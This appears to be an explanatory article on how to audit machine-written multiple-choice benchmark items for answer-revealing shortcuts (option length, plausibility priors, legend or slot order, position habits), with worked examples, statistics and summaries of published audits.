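# How to tell whether machine-generated test questions measure multi-step reasoning or reward shortcuts

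## What a multiple-choice item is meant to measure, and how it can be answered another way

A multiple-choice item is a test question with a fixed list of answers, one of which its author has marked as correct. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models, consist largely of such items. Language models now write many of them, which makes a large benchmark cheap to build. A developer runs a model through a few hundred or a few thousand items and publishes the percentage it answers correctly. Readers take a high percentage as evidence that the model has the skill the items are meant to test, such as reading charts or reasoning in several steps. But a solver, human or machine, can often pick the right option without using that skill.

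Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. They count 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as multiple choice. The format's main appeal is that any person or script can score it.

### The parts of an item, and what guessing earns

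In a multiple-choice item, the stem is the question text, the key is the correct option, and the distractors are the wrong options, which should tempt a solver who has misunderstood something. Many items also include a passage or a figure.

A solver who picks at random among K options is right with probability 1/K, so the chance baseline for four options is 25%. When items have different numbers of options, *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six sets of medical image questions, averages 1/K over the items. This gives a baseline of about 17% for one of the sets and 25% for another.

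These baselines are averages. A model that guesses on 300 four-option items will seldom get exactly 75 right. The spread is usually measured by the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the expected score and n is the number of items. With p = 0.25 and n = 300, the standard error is √(0.1875/300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, so pure guessing scores between about 20% and 30% in nineteen runs out of twenty. A score of 28% with the chart hidden therefore doesn't show that the items leak their answers. A score of 35% is four standard errors above chance and needs an explanation other than luck. The standard error shrinks slowly as items are added, from 4.3 points with 100 items to 1.25 with 1,200.

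The formula assumes that items are independent, but questions about the same chart are not, so the real uncertainty is often larger. Audits also tend to compare two scores, such as those with and without the chart. If both scores are near 25% and come from separate sets of 300 items, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Using the same items under both conditions usually reduces this error.

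### An invented item

In an invented example, a line chart plots the yield of a reaction against temperature for four catalysts. All four lines are straight from 40 °C to 80 °C, where the chart ends. The legend lists the catalysts in the order Q, R, P, S.

| Catalyst, in legend order | Yield at 40 °C | Yield at 80 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 48% | 72% |
| R | 78% | 54% |
| P | 35% | 42% |
| S | 22% | 30% |

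The solver sees the chart but not the table. The stem reads: "How does the yield of catalyst R change between 40 and 80 °C, and which catalyst overtakes it?" The options are:

- A. It rises steadily, and S overtakes it.
- B. It stays level, and P overtakes it.
- C. It falls from about 78% to about 54% as heat deactivates the catalyst, and Q overtakes it near 65 °C.
- D. It falls slightly, and S overtakes it.

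The correct answer is C. Someone working from the chart reads R's yield at 40 °C and 80 °C, finds that it falls by 24 points, then looks for a line that starts below R and ends above it. Only Q does, and the two lines cross at about 65 °C.

A solver who has never seen the chart has good reason to choose option C. It runs to about twenty words and the others to seven each, and it is the only option with numbers in it. It also gives a familiar cause, since many catalysts lose activity when they get hot. The chart shows nothing about causes, so that phrase came from somewhere else. A solver who can see the chart can still skip some of the work, because only C mentions Q, and anyone who spots the crossing can answer without reading any values.

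A ranking variant of the item uses the same chart and asks the solver to order the four catalysts by yield at 80 °C, highest first. The key is "Q, R, P, S". One distractor, "R, Q, P, S", gives the order at 40 °C, which a solver who read the wrong end of the chart would choose. But the legend lists the catalysts in the same order as the key, so a solver can earn the mark by copying the legend from top to bottom instead of reading the four values and sorting them.

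### What a correct answer is evidence of

Testing theorists use the word construct for the ability that a score should reflect. For the catalyst item, the construct is something like reading values off a chart, comparing them and locating a crossing. A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers intended. Psychologists first developed this idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can verify directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on benchmarks for language models, treats it as central for abstract abilities such as "reasoning" for much the same reason.

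The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of a test's scores, not to the test itself. The same set of items can support one interpretation of its scores and fail to support another. For example, a score of 80% on 300 items like the catalyst one might be decent evidence that a model knows some chemistry but poor evidence that it reads charts.

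The respondent matters as well. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which deals with psychological tests given to language models, makes the point that a scale validated on people does not stay valid merely because a model can produce plausible answers to it. Suppose a teacher tries the catalyst item on twelve-year-olds. Few of them will have heard of heat deactivation, so the mention of it gives little away. To a model trained on the chemistry literature the same words are a strong hint. (The length of option C might help both.)

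Messick used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for this problem, where extraneous clues let some people answer correctly in ways unrelated to the construct. In the AI literature, "shortcut" means nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues describe an intended route and a shortcut route to the same answer, and define a shortcut as a signal irrelevant to the construct that lets a solver beat chance without the intended route.

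Whether a way of answering counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. A solver who rules out option A because catalysts seldom improve steadily as they heat up is using knowledge of chemistry. A chemistry exam is meant to test that knowledge, but using it in a test of chart reading is a shortcut. Wang and colleagues therefore judge cues item by item. A chest tube visible in an X-ray may be the finding that the question asks about, or it may reveal a diagnosis that the solver should have reached from the lungs.

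This leaves room for argument, as Messick saw. Skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant if the construct is mathematical knowledge, but part of the construct if it is a broader "mathematical power". Benchmarks of scientific figures raise the same difficulty, because their designers often want to measure both subject knowledge and figure reading. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, offer a more workable criterion for tests of visual understanding. They count any pattern that makes the image redundant as an exploitable shortcut, whatever its origin. By that standard, a model can use its knowledge of chemistry on the catalyst item as long as it still needs the chart to answer.

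### Three families of shortcut

The catalyst item contains three sorts of cue, and different audits detect them.

An option artefact is a property of the options' wording or form that predicts the key, such as the length or precision of option C. Wang and colleagues screen for many others, including grammatical mismatches, absolute words such as "never", "all of the above" options, and words that the stem shares with one option. *MMRA* (2024), which presents a benchmark of questions about relations between images, reports that human annotators often gave the correct answer more detail than the other options without realising it.

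Whether a surface feature such as option length gives away the answer depends on the other items in the benchmark. If the correct answer is the longest option in a quarter of the four-option items, length carries no information. If it is the longest in 60% of them, always choosing the longest option scores 60%. A single item is not enough to tell which case applies, though a solver may have learned from other tests to expect the longest option to be correct.

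A semantic prior is general knowledge or plausibility that helps a solver find the key without the figure or passage. For example, knowing that heat tends to harm catalysts rules out options A and B, so a solver who guesses between C and D has a 50% chance of being right. Priors can help even without the stem. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, examined whether the right answer is the option people write about most. In their example, the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, and if Paris is correct, its fame is a cue. For each item, they retrieved passages from a large body of text such as Wikipedia, using only the options as the query, assigned each passage to the option it most resembled, and picked the option with the most passages. Across three sets of science exam questions, this rule scored up to 9.0% above the guessing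 baseline. They chose factual recall questions, where they expected differences in prevalence to be most pronounced, so the effect may well be weaker for options like those of the catalyst item.

Ordinal leakage is order information that predicts the key: the slot the key occupies, its rank among numerical options, or the order in which a legend, table or passage lists things. The term has no settled definition, and researchers who study parts of the phenomenon use other names. In *LegendBench*, a benchmark about chart legends, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe legend-order shortcuts, where a model uses an entry's place in the legend as a proxy for the rank of its line in the plot. They point out that this shortcut and a real reading of the legend can give identical answers until someone changes the legend. Ordinal leakage is a property of the items and is easy to confuse with position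 habit, the tendency of some models to choose certain slots whatever those slots contain. The two can combine, as when a model that tends to choose slot C does well on a benchmark that puts too many of its keys there.

These families of shortcuts overlap. The phrase "as heat deactivates the catalyst" makes option C longer and more specific, which is an option artefact, and it also appeals to background knowledge, which is a semantic prior. Deleting the phrase weakens both, so an editor who does this will not know which one the model was using. Brown and colleagues classify shortcuts differently, as knowledge-based or statistical.

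### Cues that people left behind

The standard way to look for such cues is to hide part of the input and see how much the score drops. Researchers were already doing this when crowd workers, rather than machines, wrote the items.

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a photograph. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built the best-known dataset for this task and told the question writers to ask only questions that required the image. Their best network given only the question still scored 50.39% on free-form answers, compared with 57.75% for its counterpart that also received the image. People who answered without the image scored 40.81%. The network probably scored higher than they did because it was trained on the dataset's own answers and had learned which ones were common, including the exact wording that the scoring rewarded.

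Some of the regularities came from how people choose what to ask. People rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) cites an earlier experiment in which answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scored 87%.

Answer options can contain cues to the correct answer. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) trained a simple network on Visual7W, a dataset with four options per question and distractors written by people. The network scored 67.1% when given the question, image and options, and a version given only the options scored 52.9%. Chance is 25%, so the options alone were enough to achieve about two thirds of the full system's gain over guessing.

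The findings that made this kind of test routine in language research came in 2018, from work on natural language inference. In this task, a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it or doing neither. To build the large SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. This is similar to writing a key and its distractors. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that an off-the-shelf text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, while always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, the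 classifier scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

To write a false sentence, the workers habitually used "nobody" or "no", or said that everyone was asleep. To write a true one, they made the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". To write one that might be true, they added a purpose or a colourful adjective, which also made the sentence longer. The fault lies in how these patterns are distributed across the dataset, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that they don't make any single sentence wrong.

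In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their model did significantly better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, with the largest relative gains on the two datasets where people had written the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. It did no better than that baseline on the test sets of the other four, so this kind of leakage is common but not inevitable.

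In one study, replacing the crowd workers with language models made the labels easier to guess from the hypotheses alone. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences, against 72% on the workers'. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions. A classifier trained on the human sentences did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on held-out human ones, which suggests that GPT-4's sentences contained the same patterns as the workers', but more uniformly. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may be less repetitive.

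### How a language model writes an item, and where the cues get in

Most pipelines choose a source, write a question, write the key, write the distractors, and then put the options in order.

The source is a figure or video with accompanying text, such as a caption, a data table or a transcript. *SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on surgical video, starts from recorded lectures. A language model searches each transcript for moments when the surgeon comments on something visible on screen. Surgeons comment on what is clinically important, and figure captions likewise emphasize striking results. Semantic priors can enter at this stage, before anyone has written a question, because striking results often have well-known explanations. Ordinal leakage can also enter if the rows of a data table are already in the order a later question asks for.

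The model then writes a question about whatever stands out in the text. A caption mentions that R loses activity above 40 °C, so the question is about R and how the yield changes. As in the clock tower example, a solver who knows how such questions arise can guess that something happened to R.

The model writes the key next, with the caption as evidence. It can reuse the caption's numbers and qualifications, and very likely its explanation too. The key also has to be true, and true statements about data tend to need detail. For the catalyst item, "It falls" would have been enough, but a careful paraphrase of the caption would be "From about 78% to about 54% as heat deactivates the catalyst."

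The same model has nothing to paraphrase when it writes the distractors. It must invent three wrong but plausible statements, usually by reversing a direction or swapping a name, and these need no qualifications. Writing one option from evidence and inventing the others is probably the main way option artefacts get into machine-written items. Perez and colleagues report that in their own first drafts, correct answers and distractors differed in length, specificity, clinical detail and phrasing. Distractors from a single model also shared patterns of vocabulary and syntax, so a solver could learn to recognise them and choose the remaining option. The risk may be greatest when the solver is the model that wrote the distractors. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 113 items without showing it the questions. It scored 38.1%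 when it had written the distractors itself and 27.4% on the human-written originals of the same items, though with so few items the confidence intervals overlap.

Last, the options have to be put in order, and that order can reveal the key. A model that drafts the key first will leave it in slot A unless the pipeline shuffles the options. With numerical options, a writer who adds one lower and two higher values makes the key the second-lowest number, which it remains after shuffling. In the ranking variant, the clue is in how the key relates to the legend, so rearranging the four options doesn't remove it.

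Many pipelines add a validator, a second model that usually checks whether the source supports each item's key and whether the distractors are wrong. The catalyst item would do well on this check because it has one right answer and three wrong ones. The only flaw a strict validator could flag is that the chart does not show why the yield of R falls.

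## Checking the wording of items against rules

A validator would probably pass the catalyst item, but a person who reads only the wording will notice option C at once. Checking items against a list of writing rules takes the least effort of any audit, since it needs no test-takers and a short script can check some of the rules. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because it shows only that a cue is present, not that any solver uses it.

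### The rules and the cues they guard against

*A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) is the usual starting point. It lists 31 guidelines and checks them against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. Many of the guidelines concern clarity or layout. The guide for item writers from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) in the United States separates flaws that make an item hard for reasons unrelated to its subject from flaws that help "testwise" examinees guess. Six flaws of the second kind matter most here, and the 2002 list covers all of them except convergence.

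The best-known wording flaw is a key that is longer or more detailed than the distractors. Human writers make this mistake too, and NBME notes that teachers tend to add caveats and instructional material to the key.

Absolute words such as "always" and "never", by contrast, suggest that an option is wrong, because a single exception makes it false. A testwise examinee therefore strikes out any option that contains one. Examinees can also use grammar to eliminate options. One of NBME's examples has a stem that ends "most likely to be an", and only one of the five diagnoses, "asthma attack", begins with a vowel.

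A clang clue is a word or part of a word that the stem shares with the key. In another NBME example, a patient experiences the world as "unreal", and the key is "derealization".

Implausible distractors leave a guesser fewer options to consider. If two of four options are absurd, guessing between the other two is right 50% of the time, while the published chance baseline remains 25%. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, recommends three options because the fourth and fifth are often so implausible that no student would choose them.

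Convergence, in which the key shares more elements with the other options than any distractor does, is harder to see. In NBME's example, each option gives the form in which a local anaesthetic works best (anionic, cationic or uncharged) and whether it acts from inside or outside the nerve membrane. Three of the five options include "inside" and only one includes "anionic", which leaves "cationic, inside" and "uncharged, inside". Three of the five forms carry a charge, so the examinee picks "cationic, inside", which is the key. NBME traces the flaw to writers who start from the key and change one part at a time to make distractors. A language model told to write plausible wrong versions of a key may well do the same.

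### Rules that a script can apply

A script can turn several of these cues into baselines without human judgement. For each item, it computes a number for every option, such as its length, and chooses the option with the highest number. If n options tie for the highest number and the key is among them, the item scores 1/n of a mark. The rule's score is the average over all items, which can be compared with the chance baseline and its standard error.

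The catalyst item gives these values:

| Feature | A | B | C (key) | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 38 | 35 | 101 | 38 | C |
| Words | 7 | 7 | 20 | 7 | C |
| Different words shared with the stem | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | C |
| The same, as a share of the option's different words | 50% | 50% | 33% | 50% | A, B or D |
| Convergence | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | D |

The first three rules all pick the correct answer, but the third adds little to the other two. It favors long options, because an option with more words tends to share more of them with the stem. When the overlap is divided by the number of distinct words in the option, that advantage disappears and the rule no longer picks the correct answer. An auditor who reports only the raw overlap could mistake a length cue for a clang clue.

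For the convergence row, the script scores each option by adding the number of options that contain its direction of change to the number that contain its overtaking catalyst. Option D scores 4 because "falls" and catalyst S each appear in two options. D is a distractor, so a solver who relied on convergence would choose a wrong answer.

In the ranking variant, every option is a string of four letters, so the rules for length and stem overlap end in a tie and using them scores a quarter of a mark, the same as guessing. But suppose the writer made the distractors by swapping neighbouring letters in the key, "Q, R, P, S", to get "R, Q, P, S", "Q, P, R, S" and "Q, R, S, P". If we count the positions in which each option agrees with the other three, the key scores 6 and the distractors score 3, 4 and 3, so choosing by convergence gives the answer without the chart or the legend.

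Testers can easily try too many rules. With 300 four-option items and twenty unrelated rules, the best rule will score about 30% through luck alone. To avoid being misled by this, testers can fix the rules in advance, or choose the best one on half of the items and score it on the other half.

### BenchMarker

Simple counts can't detect an unclear stem or an absurd distractor, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thorough example, a toolkit that runs three checks on each item.

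The contamination check searches the web for an item's stem and key, and a model decides whether the item appears there almost word for word. A page that only contains the relevant knowledge doesn't count. Contamination is a separate problem from the cues above, but it also lets a model answer by remembering the item instead of using the tested skill.

The shortcut check gives three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) only the options. Each reasons step by step, chooses an answer and guesses the missing question. Another model compares the guessed question with the real one. BenchMarker reports a shortcut if the answer is right but the guessed question is wrong, by majority vote of the three. In one example, the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model that chooses the can because it is the only drink has taken a shortcut.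 A model may instead work out that the question is about recycling, which Balepur and colleagues consider more or less the same as answering the original item.

That exemption makes sense for a test of knowledge, but not for a test of figure reading. The options of the catalyst item reveal most of its question, since each describes a change and names a catalyst that overtakes another. The check would count a model that reconstructed the question and then chose C as having taken no shortcut, even though the model never saw the chart. The check also treats the model's guess at the question as evidence of how it chose its answer, and the two may have little to do with each other.

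The third check covers writing errors, using a 19-rule rubric that nursing researchers published in 2006. At least seven rules guard against giveaways: options of unequal length or detail, absolute terms, grammatical mismatch, words repeated from the stem, implausible distractors, convergence, and logical relations among the options. Seven more, on clarity, require a focused stem that states the whole problem in clear language, and forbid irrelevant information, vague terms, negative phrasing and blanks to fill in. The other five require a single best answer and numerical options in ascending order, and forbid "all of the above", "none of the above" and options such as "A and B only". BenchMarker uses a separate prompt for each rule, with a definition and six examples, and tells the judge to pass borderline cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this costs about two cents per item.

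Balepur and colleagues ran the toolkit on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. Between 25% and 64% of items broke at least two rules in the four benchmarks drawn from student exams, compared with 77% to 100% in the other eight. HellaSwag did worst, with items breaking an average of about eight rules. Its items ask the solver to pick the sentence that best continues a short description, and a language model wrote the wrong endings. Some of the violations come from this format, because 96% of the items broke the rule that a question must state a problem, which an unfinished description can hardly do. Shortcut rates were much lower, from 4% to 23%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of items correctly from the options alone, but the exemption for guessed questions cut the shortcut rate to 6%.

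They then compared the scores of ten models on flagged and unflagged items. The last row of the table leaves out the exemption.

| Reason for the flag | Accuracy on flagged items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Found online | 81% | 76% |
| Shortcut | 77% | 77% |
| Two or more writing errors | 75% | 83% |
| Correct from the options alone | 85% | 69% |

Items with writing errors were harder for the models, even though some errors can give answers away. Most of the 19 rules concern confusion or format, so a total count mixes flaws that raise scores with flaws that lower them. The total is therefore nearly useless for detecting shortcuts, which requires the results for individual rules.

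Removing the contaminated items or the shortcut items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth, a larger shift than random subsets of the same size produced. The cleaner items may also differ in subject or difficulty, so the errors may not have caused the shift.

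### How reliable the judges are

Balepur and colleagues validated the toolkit against 8,042 human judgments. Of these, 229 concern contamination, 271 concern shortcuts and 3,419 concern writing errors in benchmark items. The other 4,123 are existing labels for writing errors in university exams. For the new labels, one graduate student judged every case of a given type and a second judged a sample. The two students agreed at least 84% of the time.

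Raw agreement is a poor measure when flaws are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and equals (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance from how often each side reports a flaw. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For shortcuts, GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.61, though the annotators were judging only whether the guessed question matched the real one. For writing errors in benchmark items, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.53. On the university exams, its kappa was 0.33 and its accuracy was 86%, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have been right 93% of the time.

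Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, describe the same problem in SAQUET, an older tool that combines fixed rules with a language model. SAQUET was 94.13% accurate over 5,149 decisions, but people had marked flaws in only 356 of them. It therefore made about 302 mistakes, while a program that never reported a flaw would have made 356. Moore co-wrote both SAQUET and *BenchMarker*, so this criticism comes from someone who worked on both.

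Reliability also varies by rule. Balepur and colleagues report that Command R, the open model they recommend, has a kappa of 0.94 for "none of the above" and 0.74 for the order of numerical options, but only 0.34 for unequal length, 0.16 for words repeated from the stem and 0.09 for convergence. BenchMarker uses stronger models for those last three rules, and the models of late 2026 probably do better. But a script can measure length and repeated words exactly, so there is little reason to use a model for them. The rubric's length rule also flags an item if any option differs in length from the others, even a distractor, whereas the longest-option baseline shows whether length points to the key.

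### Flaws in items that language models wrote

*An Effectiveness Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) reports the highest flaw rates. Its researchers fed three lessons from a university course into nine commercial question generators, and pairs of raters checked the resulting 270 items against 16 guidelines. Eighty percent of the items broke at least one guideline. The most common fault was options of unequal length (30%), followed by items without exactly one correct answer (27%), implausible distractors (24%) and clues to the answer (16%). The raters had no human-written items for comparison, and they point out that people commonly write options of unequal length too.

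*AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compares 100 five-option items by GPT-4o with 100 by a panel of 26 specialists, all written for a medical exam in Hong Kong following the same guides. Expert reviewers counted 37 flaws in the model's drafts and 35 in the specialists', but the kinds of flaw differed. The specialists wrote 15 ambiguous stems, against 3 from the model, and included unnecessary information more often. The model's drafts contained six logical cues and six keys that repeated words from the stem, while the specialists' had neither flaw. Eleven of the model's items had several correct answers or none, against one of the specialists'. The reviewers found no key that stood out by length in either set. They knew which items came from the model, which may have affected their judgment.

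Machine-written distractors look like a weak point, although the specialists in that comparison wrote more implausible ones (seven against three). Examinees' choices test this more directly than reviewers' opinions. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* reports on a paediatrics exam with 25 items from each source, in which 47 of the 100 machine-written distractors and 35 of the 100 human-written ones each attracted fewer than 5% of examinees. The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 7, so it is suggestive at most. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) reports a similar weakness in reading questions for Portuguese schoolchildren. The generated items matched human ones in difficulty and in how well they separated strong pupils from weak ones, but pupils chose the human-written distractors more often.

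Other comparisons find no difference, or only weak evidence of one. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), which studied a course with 25 participants, found no superficial features that distinguished questions written with a model's help from those written without it. Moore and Diana cite a 2026 experiment in which 19 teachers produced more flawed items with AI support than without, but the teachers always did the tasks in the same order and an imperfect automatic tool counted the flaws. Overall, these studies do not show that models write worse items than people. Some evidence suggests that models leave more clues to the key and write distractors that tempt fewer examinees, which fits the way they produce options. None of the studies covered multi-step questions about figures.

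Benchmark builders also use models to rewrite existing items. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam benchmark MMLU, includes extra distractors written by a model, and average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on both versions and found that the rate of implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the rate of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about how an atomic number changes, the key is "zero", and the model added "does not change" as a distractor. Part of the extra difficulty is therefore spurious, because a solver who knows the answer to such an item still has to guess which wording is marked correct.

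### Flags and guessing

A visible flaw may not help anyone guess the answer. Moore and Diana summarise an analysis of 7,126 science and mathematics questions on a learning platform, which compared automatic flags with how difficult the questions were for students. Items in which the longest option was correct were easier, as expected, but items flagged for grammatical cues or convergence were harder. The tool may have flagged the wrong items, or such flaws may be more common in hard subjects. Models might respond differently from students. Researchers can check this by removing a cue and testing the same models again, as they have done with option length.

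An item can also pass every rule and still be guessable. Suppose an editor shortens option C of the catalyst item to "It falls steeply, and Q overtakes it". All four options now have seven words, and none contains a number or a cause. But a test-taker can still rule out A and B from general knowledge about heat and catalysts. A rule about wording also wouldn't catch the legend order in the ranking variant. Simple rules can also miss combinations of weak cues. In a bank of exam questions for Ukrainian judges, no rule based on length or position scored above 30.1%, but a model shown only the options scored 38.3%.

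## Reordering the options

Researchers measure how much of a score depends on the position of the answer options by reordering or relabeling the options without changing their text.

An ordinary benchmark run does not separate three effects: the uneven placement of correct answers across positions, the model's preference for certain positions, and option order that carries information, as when numerical options run from smallest to largest.

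### Where writers put the key

Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess where*, found that people writing a single question favour the middle slots over the outer ones for the correct answer by up to three or four to one, and that test-takers look for it there at a similar rate. They note that exam boards remove most of this skew by deliberately balancing the positions of correct answers, but examinees still favour the middle. In a typical four-option test, about 55% of the wrong answers examinees choose are in the two central slots. Questions with the correct answer in the middle are therefore easier, and they separate strong examinees from weak ones less well. Bar-Hillel (2019), in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, compares a test to hide-and-seek, in which random placement is the only strategy that no guesser can exploit.

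Language models also place keys unevenly, and the pattern differs by model family. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option items about school subjects and news articles, and five models that accept images write items about pictures. Llama models favoured slot A for school subjects and pictures, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models towards B and C. Almost all the models underused D. Instructing them to balance the key across the set made the distribution more even, especially for large models and those trained to reason, but smaller models still had difficulty.

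The key's slot seems to be partly settled before the model writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations as it wrote the stem, and the classifier predicted the key's slot better than chance. Altering those activations in Llama 3.2 3B moved the key from A to B in up to 22% of the items tested. A benchmark builder can easily remove any skew in the key's position by shuffling the options afterwards with a script. Otherwise, a solver can exploit it. In the bank of questions for Ukrainian judges, a solver who always answers A scores 28.9%, because the key is in slot A that often.

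### Position habits

Models also favour certain answer positions when they answer questions. In tests with four options, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first position most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. These preferences can be extreme when a model has little other information. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports that, with the question hidden, Ministral 8B chose A on 2% of the Ukrainian items and Llama 3.1 8B chose it on 92%.

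A preference for slot A can look like a leak in the items. If Llama 3.1 8B scores above 25% on a bank with many correct answers in slot A, the score alone doesn't show whether the model recognised anything in the options.

### Forcing the key into each slot

The forced-placement test distinguishes a model's habit of picking certain answer positions from its response to the content of the options. An auditor shows the model every item four times, with the correct answer in slot A, then B, then C, then D, and keeps the distractors in the same relative order.

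Suppose the model's choice ignores what the options say. It then chooses slot j at some fixed rate q_j, wherever the key is. When every key is in slot j, the model is right exactly as often as it chooses that slot, so its accuracy is q_j. It must choose one of the four slots each time, so

q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D = 1.

The four accuracies therefore also add up to 1 and average 0.25, however strongly the model favors certain positions. A model that always answers A scores 100% in one round and 0% in the other three. If the sum is reliably above 1, the options' content is influencing the choice.

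*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* applied this test, with the questions hidden, to 400 of the Ukrainian items from a subset already filtered for guessability.

| Model | Gap between best and worst slot | Sum of the four accuracies | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% | 23.9% to 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% | 32.5% to 38.9% |
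| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% | 46.1% to 54.2% |

Amazon's Nova Pro has a moderate position habit, and its sum is not clearly different from 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a severe position habit. It chose the last slot 45.0% of the time and the first only 7.7%, and its accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the key in A to 65.0% with the key in D. But its accuracy in every slot was higher than its habit alone would produce, so it was also using the content of the options. GPT-5.6 had almost no position habit and used the content most. A strong position habit is therefore a poor guide to how much information a model can get from the options.

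A sum above 1 could come from length, plausibility or the memory of a published exam, and the test doesn't show which. A model that uses the content might still have a sum of 1, if it recognises the key in some items and chooses an attractive distractor in others. The question also has to be hidden. If the model can see it, any competent model's sum will be well above 1, and the test shows only how much the habit distorts its accuracy from slot to slot.

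### Subtracting the habit from a single run

Forced placement needs four runs. A cheaper correction uses one run and asks what the model's habit would have earned by itself. If the model chooses slot j at rate q_j and a share k_j of the keys is there, a choice that ignores content is right at the rate

q_A·k_A + q_B·k_B + q_C·k_C + q_D·k_D.

This is the same calculation as the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa, with the model and the answer key as the two judges.

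On the full filtered set of 8,128 Ukrainian items, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% with the questions hidden. It gave a readable answer to 7,886 of them, which makes the standard error about half a point, so the score is more than eight standard errors above 25%. Luck can't explain that, but habit can:

| Slot | Share of the model's choices | Share of the keys | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.290 | 0.267 |
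| B | 0.00 | 0.245 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.241 | 0.017 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.223 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.286, or 0.287 with unrounded rates, which leaves an excess of only half a point. The correction can also increase a model's margin over chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose D on 42% of the items, and D is the correct answer least often, so the model's letter preferences alone would have given it a score of 23.8%. Its actual score of 32.0% is about 8 points above that, compared with 7 points above ordinary chance.

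If each slot holds exactly a quarter of the correct answers, the formula gives 0.25 whichever slots a model prefers. This explains a result in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which moved the correct answers of a teaching exam into each slot in turn. Some models avoided slot D, but their scores on the original exam, where the correct answers are spread almost evenly across the slots, were very close to their averages over the four placements.

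Unlike forced placement, the correction is less reliable when correct answers are very unevenly spread across the slots, because a model's choices reflect the content of the question as well as positional habit. If 70% of a bank's correct answers are in slot A and 10% are in each of the other three, a model that identifies every correct answer will choose A 70% of the time, and the formula will attribute 52% of its perfect score to habit.

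### Questions made of random words

Some benchmark runs show the model a few solved examples before each question, and these examples can also hint at which slot holds the answer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) demonstrated this in *ABCD* with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions. Each question and its four options are random words, and the correct option is chosen at random, so a model should score 25%.

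They tested 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, with five solved examples before each question. In most runs, they moved the correct answer to the same chosen position in the examples and the test question. For instance, if the answer to all five examples was A, the answer to the test question was also A. The models' average scores ranged from 40% to 95%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models that reached 95%, explicitly referred to the earlier answers in its written reasoning.

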